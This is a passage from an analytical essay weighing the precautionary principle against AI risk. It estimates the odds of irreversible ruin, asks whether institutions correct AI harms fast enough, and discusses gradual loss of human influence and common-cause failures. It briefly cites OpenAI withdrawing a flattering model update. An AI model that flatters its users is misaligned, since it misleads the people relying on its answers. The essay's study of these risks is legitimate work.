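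Taleb and colleagues anticipated part of this. They restricted the precautionary principle to irreversible harms that could spread everywhere, which excludes crossing a road or a local nuclear accident. But they applied it to genetically modified crops, which few plant scientists regard as a threat to humanity. The restriction is sound, but people can disagree about which harms meet it.

The risk of permanent ruin depends heavily on whether people can recover from side effects. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe from AI, but people would recover from 99 out of 100 such catastrophes. The chance of ruin is then 0.01% a year and about 1% over a century, rather than the roughly 63% it would be if people could never recover. Most measured side effects don't belong in this calculation because people can reverse them, for example by relearning a skill or changing their minds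 again.

The calculation also requires the risk to stay constant. If it started at 1% a year and halved every decade as people learned, the total chance of ruin would be about 18%, however long they continued. Uncertainty also lowers the total. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero, the average is still 1%, but because there is no risk in half the cases, the chance of ruin within a century is about 43%.

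### Where the two sides part

Much depends on whether institutions correct mistakes faster than people come to depend on the systems that make them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped 96 years after the first credible warning. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that organisations change slowly applies to repair as well as to adoption. If hospitals take ten years to reorganise around AI, slow adoption helps if their regulator understands the effects in five years, but not if it takes fifteen. The EU has already postponed its main rules for many high-risk systems, while the use of generative AI has kept growing. These trends show a risk but not yet a failure, because using a chatbot is still a long way from depending on one.

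The sides also disagree about whether alternatives to AI would survive. In Critch and Russell's story, companies that insist on keeping human workers go out of business, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of anyone who resists. This is plausible for companies that compete on price, but less so for public bodies, which can pay for skills that no market rewards. The US Naval Academy, for example, resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015 in case satellite navigation failed. A few hundred trained people can be enough to teach a skill again, so keeping an alternative alive costs far less than refusing to use AI. Human influence is harder to keep in reserve, because a small group that still knows how to govern without AI may have no power to do so.

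Finally, a permanent loss would have to happen nearly everywhere, since any region that escaped could help the others recover. Suppose each of the world's ten regions has a 10% chance of a collapse it couldn't recover from alone. If the collapses were independent, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. If there were also a 1% chance of a common cause that brought down every region, the chance of losing all ten would be just over 1%, almost all of it from the common cause.

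Shared models are one possible common cause, and using a wider variety of models would reduce that danger to the extent that they err differently. Kulveit and colleagues describe another common cause, the pressure to replace people with AI. A company in Lagos and a ministry in Seoul could both face that pressure even if they used unrelated AI systems, so variety among the models would not help. Countries would have to respond to the pressure differently, or agree to resist it together.
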